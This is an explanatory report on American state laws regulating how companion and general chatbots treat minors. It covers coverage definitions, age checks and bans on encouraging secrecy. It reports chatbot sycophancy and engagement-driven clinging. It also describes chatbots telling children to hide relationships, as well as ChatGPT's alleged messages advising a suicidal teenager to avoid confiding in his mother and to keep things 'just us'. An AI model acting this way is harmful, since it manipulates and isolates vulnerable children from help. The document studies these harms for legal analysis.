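# Regulating chatbots that isolate children or displace their human relationships

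## How chatbots that befriend children came to be regulated

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It speaks in everyday language and in the first person, has a consistent personality, expresses sympathy and, in many products, draws on what the user wrote days or weeks earlier. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi offer this openly. The user picks or designs a character, often with a face, and talks to it as a friend, mentor, therapist or romantic partner. Since 2025, American states have passed laws on how such systems may treat minors (people under 18). The earliest laws mainly required operators (the people or companies that make a chatbot available to users) to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Laws signed in September and October 2026 also regulate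 how the chatbot relates to the child, including whether it may profess affection, invite the child to rely on it for comfort or suggest hiding their conversations.

General assistants can also serve as companions. ChatGPT and Gemini, too, write in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A teenager can open ChatGPT for help with an essay and stay to talk about a quarrel. Researchers who followed users for six months called this shift from tasks to intimacy "relational drift", according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. The same study reports a 2025 British survey in which 79% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the one they preferred. The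 UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

### Flattery and clinging without intent

The language model inside a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Its agreeableness comes largely from a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare candidate answers and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely. People tend to prefer answers that take their side, and their ratings do not distinguish helpful answers from merely pleasing ones. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards sycophancy, which means affirming users at the expense of accuracy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an experiment that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. AI answers endorsed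 deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct by users 49% more often than human answers did, and people who received flattering answers trusted the system more and wanted to use it again. Flattery will therefore look like quality to a company that tracks user satisfaction.

Clinging can similarly arise from design for repeat use. Companies whose revenue depends on how long and how often people use a product have reason to keep features that lengthen sessions or bring users back, such as a follow-up question at the end of each answer, a teaser, a reward for logging in daily, or a memory of personal details. A chatbot that answers "goodbye" with "I'll miss you" may keep some users talking for another ten minutes. The chatbot can pick up that line from the many human partings in its training text, and a process that favours longer conversations can favour the line too, without any engineer writing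 it. JCOTS concludes that such features can cause harm even when developers don't intend it, though it also describes some designs that deliberately make leaving difficult. A law that covered only companies that meant to make a child dependent would miss much of this harm.

### How many minors use chatbots

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American 13- to 17-year-olds used chatbots and 28% did so almost daily. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found in a nationally representative survey of the same age group that 72% had used AI companions, more than half of them at least a few times a month. Companions should be the smaller category, so the two surveys must have counted different things. Minnesota's attorney general reported in February 2025 that roughly half of teenagers used companion chatbots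 and 11% used them daily.

Using chatbots for emotional help is less common. Researchers from RAND and Harvard estimated that 13.1% of young Americans, about 5.4 million people, had asked generative AI for mental health advice. Their sample included young adults, whose rate was 22.2%, so the rate among minors must be below 13.1%. These surveys show that exposure is widespread, but they do not measure how many children form an attachment or see less of their friends because of it.

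### Lawsuits and the first laws

Parents went to court before legislatures acted. By October 2024 the family of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, had sued Character.AI. A Texas family sued the company the same year, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged their autistic teenage son to harm himself, turned him against his parents and suggested that killing them would be a justified response to limits on his screen time. In September 2025 the family of Juliana Peralta, who had died at 13 in November 2023, filed a suit alleging that Character.AI chatbots had manipulated her emotions and encouraged her isolation. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended chat. In January 2026 the company and Google, its co-defendant, settled several of the suits, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology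 Committee* (2026). Those cases ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

Lawsuits over general assistants began in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. They alleged, among other things, that ChatGPT had discouraged him from turning to his family. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

The first laws addressed a narrower problem than these complaints did. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025: California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah. New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to the technology news site AlgeriaTech (2026). It requires operators to remind every user at least every three hours that the companion is not human, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis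 services. It contains no special protections for minors.

California's SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, and took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter companion bill, AB 1064, but promised to work on a new one the following year.

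Reminding users that a chatbot is a machine corrects a mistaken belief, but users seem able to become attached without that belief. Fraser and colleagues, in a January 2026 paper that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, report that users often know no person is there and still find the contact meaningful. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter setting out parents' reports that some chatbots had told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents, and that others had kept children talking by claiming to be human and to feel abandoned. A reminder every three hours would not have stopped the first kind of message and would have addressed only part of the second.

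### The laws of 2026

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure that would have set comprehensive rules for chatbots. Child-safety and civil-society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature, and the two sponsors halted the effort. California legislators built on much of the measure's framework in the bill that became SB 1119.

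Other states moved at the same time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One reason so many concerned minors, JCOTS suggests, is that a White House executive order discouraging state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Governors in Oregon and Idaho signed chatbot laws around the start of April, and Nebraska followed within weeks. Arizona's governor vetoed a bill in June. By 1 September twelve states had companion-chatbot laws, two of them the 2025 laws of New York and California, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. (JCOTS, counting chatbot laws more broadly, had reached 16 states by the end of July.)

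All twelve laws require disclosure and a crisis protocol. All but New York's and Rhode Island's also impose duties towards minors, and in most of the newer laws these duties cover emotional manipulation, dependency or techniques for prolonging use. So the shift from requiring disclosure to regulating children's relationships with chatbots began in the spring of 2026, in laws that drew less attention than the two that followed.

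Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI, which his parents were suing, supported it. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still requires notices and crisis referrals. It also turns off the chatbot's memory of past conversations for minors by default, limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, and requires reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs. Several of these outputs concern the bond between chatbot and child, including romantic interest, claims to a unique understanding of the child, and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

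Adam's Law also amends SB 243. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new obligations begin on 1 July. The clause deleting SB 243's three duties towards known minors has no delayed date, so on the face of the text those duties lapse six months before their replacements begin. During those six months, the rules on suicidal users and misleading impersonation continue, as does a general warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but the mandatory break reminder and the specific duty on sexual material do not.

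The European Union's proposed KIDS Act followed on 17 September 2026. It will not bind any company until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

New York returned to the subject on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B. The bill's sponsor developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. The law forbids twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" in chatbots that interact with minors, including claims to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, flattery, and encouragement of secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026) that the law shows states moving beyond disclosure and crisis protocols to regulate how chatbots are designed. Gluck added that several categories are broad or undefined,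 leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 companion law | 2025 | 5 November 2025 | Disclosure and crisis referral for all users |
| California, SB 243 | October 2025 | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 | Disclosure and crisis referral, with three extra duties towards known minors that SB 1119 deletes |
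| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 2026 | In force by 1 September 2026 | Disclosure, crisis referral and protections for minors |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington | 2026 | 2027 | Disclosure and crisis referral; all but Rhode Island add protections for minors |
| California, SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; most duties from 1 July 2027; first audits due by 1 January 2029 | Default limits and reasonable measures against listed outputs |
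| New York, S9051B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Prohibition of twelve categories of feature |

### The five parts of a rule

A chatbot might tell a 15-year-old not to mention their conversations to her mother. Whether the operator has broken the law depends on which systems, users and conduct the rule covers, how strict the duty is and how it is enforced.

A chatbot that carries nothing over from one conversation to the next may fall outside a law limited to systems that sustain relationships, but may still fall under Colorado's, which covers bots that simulate human conversation. The law must also cover the user. Most states protect the girl only once the operator knows, or has reason to know, that she is a minor, while Adam's Law requires operators either to determine users' ages or to apply its protections for children to everyone. California's new list and New York's both cover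 encouragement to conceal, but a chatbot that merely never suggested talking to her mother would be a harder case. California requires reasonable measures, so an operator that took sensible precautions may not be liable for a stray message, whereas New York prohibits the feature. The attorney general can sue in either state, and in California so can other public prosecutors and, if the message caused her actual harm, the girl herself.

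## Which chatbots and which users the rules cover

Chatbot laws define the systems they regulate in three main ways. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs. New York's new law covers almost any generative AI that holds a conversation, and Colorado's covers publicly available services that simulate human conversation. The differences matter most for tutoring software and for general assistants such as ChatGPT, which have far more teenage users than dedicated companion chatbots do.

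### Three definitions

California's definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, and Adam's Law keeps it. It covers an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong conclude that a chatbot can meet this definition even if the company didn't design it for companionship. The chatbot only has to be able to recall past interactions and meet social needs when someone prompts it to, so the definition probably covers some general assistants.

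Adam's Law requires operators to switch off memory of past conversations for children by default. An operator might then argue that a chatbot without memory cannot sustain a relationship and so is not a companion chatbot. This argument looks weak where memory is only a setting, because the definition concerns what the system is able to do and a parent can switch memory back on. It would be stronger for a product that never had a memory feature.

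New York's S9051B defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system with a written or spoken language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", according to the text of the law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The definition does not require companionship. The state's 2025 companion law is much narrower, covering systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue, according to *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing the new bill from The Business Council, an employers' group. A chatbot that does none of these things could therefore fall outside the 2025 law but still be covered by S9051B.

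Colorado's act applies to an AI system that is accessible to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The act doesn't require the system to have a memory or be able to form a bond. The word "primarily" leaves some room for argument about whether the act covers assistants, which simulate conversation mostly to do something else, such as correct an essay. But the law firm Seyfarth reads the act as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots.

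The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would count a chatbot as publicly accessible even if users must sign up or pay, but would exclude tools that only a company's own staff can access. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Final rules were still pending at a hearing on 26 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

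### Four products under three laws

| Product | California | New York, S9051B | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant | Probably covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| School tutor | Depends on its memory and manner | Covered, unless it has only an exempt purpose and cannot respond outside it | Exempt in the Senate committee's version, if not designed for companionship |
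| Shop's service bot | Exempt | Exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics | Exempt in the House version |

The role-play app meets every definition. The general assistant meets New York's easily and probably meets the other two.

Tutoring chatbots are the hardest to classify. California has no exemption for schools, although Adam's Law excludes colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings and employers that offer one to their own staff. A high-school tutoring chatbot is outside the law only if it fails the capability test. A program that marks algebra and keeps no record of the pupil probably fails, but one that has a name, a warm manner and a memory of the pupil's bad day last week may pass. The college exclusion depends on the institution and not on the student's age, so, oddly, it applies even to a 17-year-old who enrols early.

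Almost any tutor built on a language model gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so New York's law covers it unless an exemption applies. The operator may not let the tutor state or imply to a minor that it has a professional relationship with the pupil or is an authority figure, a description that roughly fits a teacher. The tutor also may not present its outputs as personal opinions, as in the Business Council's example, "I think you did a great job on that answer." The law also bars the use of "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session, but it is unclear whether a pupil's trouble with fractions counts.

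Colorado's legislators addressed tutors directly. The version that the House amended in April, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), exempted a "narrowly tailored" educational tool for limited purposes in a school setting, as long as its designers did not intend it to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotional dependence. In May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* removed "narrowly tailored" but kept the condition about companionship. The Senate amended the bill again before passing it. Under the committee's wording, a tutor that a school provides would be exempt, but a homework app that a child downloads at home might not be, because a home is probably not a school setting.

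### When an exempt tool must be unable to stray

New York exempts systems that an operator offers solely for customer service or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Both exemptions apply only if the system "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Without this condition, a company could avoid the law by calling a companion chatbot a study aid.

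The requirement that a service bot be "unable" to leave its subject may be very hard to meet. Many service bots run on general language models, which developers confine to a subject with written instructions and filters. These reduce off-topic answers, but a persistent user can sometimes get round them. Few such bots will qualify if "unable" means that no user could ever draw the bot off its subject, but many will if it means that the bot declines off-topic requests in ordinary use. S9051B does not define the word, though it allows the attorney general to make rules.

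Suppose a girl tells a shoe shop's bot that she wants to die. If the bot gives her a helpline number, then on a literal reading it has responded outside its purpose and may have lost its exemption. A court would probably avoid that result, but a cautious company might not rely on that.

The House version in Colorado instead exempted shopping and customer-service tools based on their primary purpose, even if they could discuss other subjects. A tool confined to a narrow topic was exempt only if it could not produce sexually explicit output or maintain a dialogue about suicide or self-harm. That wording targets the dangerous conversations themselves. A single referral to a crisis line is arguably not a dialogue, so a tool that gives one could remain exempt. The drawback is that a shopping bot can chat with a lonely child for an hour and still be exempt.

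The states differ in the same way on games. California exempts certain video-game bots, and Colorado's House version exempted game characters that talk only about the game. New York has no exemption for games. Under S9051B, output is unsafe if it suggests that the system is a fictional human character, so a game character that uses generative AI to play a medieval knight would seem to be forbidden for minors.

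The Senate committee in Colorado also added an exemption for features inside other software if they are not designed for companionship, are not part of a social media platform and are not themselves a "conversational artificial intelligence service". The last condition is circular, because the exemption is supposed to settle whether a feature is such a service.

### Knowing, suspecting and estimating

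Even when a law covers a chatbot, its operator needs to know which users are minors. Under an actual-knowledge standard, duties begin only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. SB 243 used this standard for its duties towards minors. The standard spares adults age checks, but it gives companies a reason not to ask users their age. A company that never collects birth dates may know of almost no minors among its users, however many children use its product.

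Many states also cover cases where the operator has reason to know that a user is a minor. A user who mentions her ninth-grade homework or signs up with a school email address gives the operator grounds to conclude that she is a minor, even if she never states her age. This standard makes it harder for a company to ignore evidence it already has, but does not require it to look for more.

Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders and other users. An age range is enough, according to the legislature's final fiscal note, the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The duties towards minors begin when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor, in the words of the legislature's summary of the enacted act.

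An age model might put a user at 80% likely to be under 18, but it is unclear whether that counts as knowing the user is a minor. The House version from April would have applied the duties when an operator had "reasonable certainty", which is closer to what an estimate can provide. The summary of the enacted act does not mention that phrase, so an operator could argue that it does not know a user is a minor when its model shows only that this is probable.

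California's rule is the strictest of these for operators, which must either determine users' ages or protect everyone. An operator that protects everyone need not check ages, but it may not lift the default settings for a user until it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. Adults would therefore start with no memory, no push notifications and a limit of two hours a day. That may be tolerable for a small app aimed at families, but it is hard to imagine for an assistant that adults use throughout the day. Most large operators will presumably determine ages instead.

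### From operating system to app

For apps, California relies on a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act. Eichen and Leong describe a process that runs as follows:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or tablet, the operating system collects the user's age.
2. When the user downloads and opens a chatbot app, the app's developer must request an age signal.
3. The operating system or app store sends back one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
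4. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.
5. The operator links the bracket to the user's account and applies the protections if the user is a minor.

The fourth step removes much of the incentive not to ask a user's age, because developers must request the signal and can't claim ignorance once they receive it. But the signal describes the account, so if a mother sets up a tablet as her own and hands it to her 12-year-old, the chatbot will receive an adult bracket.

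If the girl opens the same chatbot in a web browser on a laptop, the browser may supply no usable signal. The operator must then fall back on California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general proposed regulations under that law in May 2026 and was due to finalise them by the end of the year. As proposed, they would allow government identification, age estimation from a facial image, and cryptographic methods that confirm whether a user is a minor without revealing anything else. Asking users to tick a box saying they are over 18 would not be enough, nor would an age limit in the terms of service.

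In an app, the age check can happen without an adult noticing, but in a browser the adult may have to show a face or a document. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same estimation techniques to meet Colorado's requirements. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also divides minors into the same three age brackets.

### New York's two conditions

S9051B prohibits an operator from providing an unsafe feature to any user in the state unless the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The ban therefore applies to adults too, until the operator has checked their age. The Associated Press described the bill more narrowly, as prohibiting unsafe features when a chatbot interacts with a child under 18.

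A covered minor is a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor. Operators must also check users' ages, and an operator that never checks breaks the law even if the user is an adult. Without this duty, the definition would reward companies for not finding out a user's age, since a user of unknown age is not a covered minor.

Actual knowledge still matters after the age check. Suppose a permitted method wrongly classes a 15-year-old as an adult. The operator may provide the features because it has checked her age and does not know that she is a minor. If it later learns her real age, she becomes a covered minor and it must withdraw them. The statute does not settle whether a remark about ninth grade, in a chat log that no employee has read, gives the operator actual knowledge.

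The Business Council argued that the two standards contradict each other, and the drafting is clumsy. Read literally, the condition requires the operator to determine that it does not know the user to be a minor, which is a question about the operator's own knowledge. The law's interim rules on age checks refer more sensibly to "minor or adult status", and a court would probably read the condition as referring to that status too.

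Those interim rules apply until the attorney general's regulations take effect. An age-check method must reasonably guard against circumvention and retain as little personal information as possible. An operator may rely on users' own statement of their age only when they say they are minors. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it. Operators had nine weeks between Hochul's signature and the law's effective date, which LaCasse called a short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

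### The dispute over tutors and general assistants

A law that covers only products sold as companions would leave out most of the chatbots children confide in. Few people who seek emotional support from AI use such a product, and Adam Raine's parents sued over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. A broader definition covers these assistants, but also software that few people would think of as a companion.

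In a memo on an earlier draft of New York's bill, the Business Council said the bill would cover products including reading aids, language-learning apps, accessibility tools and homework helpers. It argued that if companies withdrew these products, the pupils most harmed would be those from poorer families, who may use AI in place of a private tutor. It also objected that age checks would force operators to collect sensitive data about adults, and raised constitutional concerns. Legislators later dropped some of the provisions it opposed, including a ban on first-person pronouns and a right for individuals to sue. They also replaced the term "advanced chatbot" with "covered AI companion" but barely changed the definition. The signed law has no exemption for education, so the objection about AI tutoring still applies.

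The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made a similar case in its letter of 4 June, *S 9051/A 10379* (2026). It warned that the bill would effectively eliminate tutoring that adapts to the pupil and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners, and might push minors towards foreign or underground companion services. It also asked legislators to protect only children under 13, the age limit in federal children's privacy law, arguing that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs wider access than a 7-year-old playing games. That is a fair argument for treating age groups differently, but limiting the whole law to children under 13 would defeat much of its purpose. It would not have protected Juliana Peralta, Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, who were all 13 or older.

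The sponsors answered mainly by pointing to the harm. Assemblymember Alex Bores acknowledged significant opposition from technology and business groups but argued that legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Senator Kristen Gonzalez said innovation must not "come at the expense of children's safety", in a press release quoted by Hoodline (2026). In Colorado, Representative Javier Mabrey argued that every day of delay left young people talking to technology designed to encourage emotional dependence, according to The Denver Gazette's *Bipartisan Colorado bill targeting AI chatbot risks advances*.

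Raine's case is a good reason to cover general assistants but a weaker one to cover a reading aid. The Business Council overstated the bill's effect when it claimed that S9051B would effectively ban minors from essential tools. The bill prohibits certain features, and a tutoring chatbot can explain fractions without offering opinions or posing as a teacher. But language models produce such statements unpredictably, and a small education company may not be able to suppress all of them. Colorado's proposed exemption for school tools not designed for companionship would have spared many of these companies while leaving general assistants covered.

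## Encouraging secrecy and discouraging a child from seeking help

Chatbot laws tend not to distinguish between four things that a chatbot might urge a child to do. It might urge the child to hide their conversations ("Don't tell your mum what we talk about"), hide that they use the chatbot ("Delete the app before she checks your phone"), hide a problem ("Nobody needs to know you've stopped eating"), or avoid seeking help ("A counsellor would only make it worse"). One message can do several of these, but they can also occur separately. A mother may know that her daughter uses the app but not what she discusses with it, and a boy can hide an eating disorder while using the chatbot openly.

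### How three states word the ban

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes "encouragement to maintain secrecy about interactions with the covered AI companion" in its list of unsafe features, under clause (j). The clause also covers encouragement to self-isolate and encouragement "to not seek help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults".

California's Adam's Law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, addresses secrecy and seeking help in separate clauses. Clause (v) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot discouraging a child from "sharing health or safety concerns with a qualified professional or appropriate adult". Clause (xiv) covers chatbots that encourage or instruct a child to "circumvent parental controls or conceal usage".

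Washington's legislature passed HB 2225 in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) has one short clause on the subject: "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults". The law firm Hunton's summary of the enacted law, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, includes the same item.

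| What the chatbot urges | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the conversations | Covered | Unclear, unless they concern health or safety | Covered |
| Hide use of the chatbot | Probably covered, as secrecy about "interactions" | Covered | Covered |
| Hide a problem | Covered if it amounts to not seeking help | Covered for health and safety concerns | Covered |
| Avoid professionals or trusted adults | Covered | Covered for health and safety concerns | Covered for parents and trusted adults; unclear for a professional the child has never met |

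The gap in California's law comes from the word "usage". Suppose a chatbot tells a girl not to show her mother her conversations with it about a boy she likes. If the mother already knows her daughter uses the app, the girl is hiding only what she wrote, and a crush is not a health or safety concern. A court might read "usage" to include the content of the chats, but the legislature used "conversations" elsewhere in the act and could have done so here.

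New York's clause on seeking help has no such limit to health and safety. A homework chatbot that tells a pupil, "You don't need to ask your teacher, I can explain it," has arguably encouraged a child not to seek help from an appropriate adult. Legislators seem unlikely to have intended that reading, but nothing in the clause rules it out.

Washington's clause looks the broadest, since "information" could mean almost anything, but it appears in a list of "manipulative engagement techniques", which the law describes as causing the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". Because "including" introduces the list, a prosecutor could argue that every listed output counts automatically. An operator could reply that an output must also have that effect, so a chatbot that advised a boy to hide a bad mark from his father would break the law only if the advice helped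 to start or prolong an emotional relationship.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

The best-known account of a chatbot encouraging secrecy comes from the lawsuit that Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, quotes messages that ChatGPT allegedly sent Adam in March 2025, in the weeks before his death.

According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT that no one else knew about his suicide attempts. After one attempt he asked whether anyone would notice the injury, and ChatGPT allegedly told him what clothing would help cover it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the injury, but she had said nothing. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was not invisible to it.

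Later that week, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT allegedly replied that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom". Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". It also allegedly offered to help him work out whom he could safely talk to, or to "keep it just here, just us".

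If ChatGPT sent these messages, it urged Adam to hide a problem and to avoid telling a parent. Only the last phrase is close to a request to keep the conversations secret, and none of the messages contains a request to hide his use of ChatGPT. A law that banned only the concealment of chatbot use would not have covered any of them. California's clause (v) and New York's clause on seeking help both closely fit the advice about his mother.

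The advice about clothing is harder to classify because Adam asked for it, and helping a child hide something is different from encouraging the child to hide it. New York's clause (j) mentions only encouragement, whereas the clause just before it, on suicide and self-harm, extends to outputs that "facilitate" them. The clothing advice might therefore fall under the self-harm clause, if it made further attempts easier, but it does not clearly fall under clause (j). California's clause (xiv) covers "instructing" as well as "encouraging", so it may apply to a chatbot that explains, on request, how to wipe a chat history before a parent looks. But that clause concerns parental controls and usage, not injuries.

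The sponsors of SB 1119 relied on these allegations when they argued for the bill. The press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, presents the allegations as established facts, including the claim that ChatGPT encouraged Adam to keep his thoughts from his family.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

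In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The filing cited Adam's statements to ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. He had also written that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they ignored him, according to a fuller copy of the same story, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

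OpenAI also argued that Adam's own "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

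ChatGPT could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still have advised him against confiding in his mother. The referrals may help OpenAI on the question of what caused his death, where the whole history matters. They would matter less under a rule against discouraging a child from seeking help. In New York, a single message that did so could be enough for a violation. In California, the referrals would be some evidence of reasonable measures, but a safeguard that produces a helpline number doesn't necessarily stop the chatbot from talking a child out of telling a parent.

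No jury has yet ruled on these claims. In early February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was in place, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among the cases. By 1 December, there were 33 suits in the group before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would exempt it from the strict rules of product liability.

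The Raines' claims rest on product liability, negligence and California's unfair-competition law. Adam died in April 2025, and none of the new secrecy clauses applies before 2027, so his parents' case is unlikely to show how courts will interpret those clauses.

### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her. The chatbot suggests that she tell a teacher or call a child-abuse helpline, and adds that she should not tell her father about the conversation. This advice is sensible, but read literally, it encourages her to keep secrets from a parent.

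California's law handles the case best. Clause (v) does not require a child to confide in a parent, and a teacher is an appropriate adult. The act's saving clause also preserves a chatbot's freedom to give children "age-appropriate information or resources concerning abuse, neglect, bullying, or other unsafe circumstances". It applies to every restricted output on the list, including the one on concealing usage. This matters because people who live with an abuser often need to hide that they have looked for help, which is why many domestic-abuse charities put a quick-exit button on their websites. Advice to delete the chat is arguably information about an unsafe circumstance, but an operator could still worry that "information or resources" covers a helpline number more clearly than it covers an instruction to hide something.

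New York's law has no saving clause. The father is not an appropriate adult, so the chatbot may steer the girl away from asking him for help. But the ban on encouraging secrecy about interactions is not limited to appropriate adults, so telling her to keep the conversation from him would seem to breach it. The attorney general's rules could clarify this.

Washington's law has no saving clause either, and its wording is the least helpful here because "parents or other trusted adults" implies that every parent is trusted. The operator's best argument is that, under the list's heading, advice to see a teacher isn't a manipulative engagement technique because it does not create or prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. The heading usually narrows the law's protection, but here it would protect the girl.

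A chatbot often will not know whether a parent is the source of danger. A child who writes that "things are bad at home" may be describing a divorce or a parent's violence. If the chatbot replies "talk to your mum or dad", it may send the child back to the abuser. The three secrecy clauses restrict chatbots from discouraging a child from seeking help, but none requires that reply. Operators can design a chatbot that asks what is wrong before suggesting whom to talk to, or one that suggests a teacher and a helpline as well as the parents.

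### The teenager who is not ready to tell

A gay 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether he should come out to his parents. It answers that he doesn't have to tell them until he is ready.

California's secrecy clauses probably do not apply, because being gay is not a health or safety concern and the answer does not conceal the boy's use of the chatbot. If he fears that his parents will beat him or throw him out, he does have a safety concern, but then the saving clause protects information about his situation. The saving clause does not protect a boy who is merely nervous, but he doesn't need it, because clause (v) is too narrow to cover his conversation, at least until his worry turns into something like depression. At that point, a chatbot should be able to explain that he can keep his sexuality private and still tell an adult that he is struggling.

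New York's clause is also unlikely to cover the answer, which concerns his sexuality and not his interactions with the chatbot. Washington's clause is more troubling because his sexuality is information he would be withholding from his parents. Whether the clause covers the answer may then depend on whether the chatbot encourages him to withhold it or only permits him to. "You can wait until you're ready" leaves the decision to him, while "don't tell them yet" is a recommendation. A cautious operator might train its chatbot to avoid the subject or to recommend telling parents every time, and the second policy would be dangerous for some teenagers.

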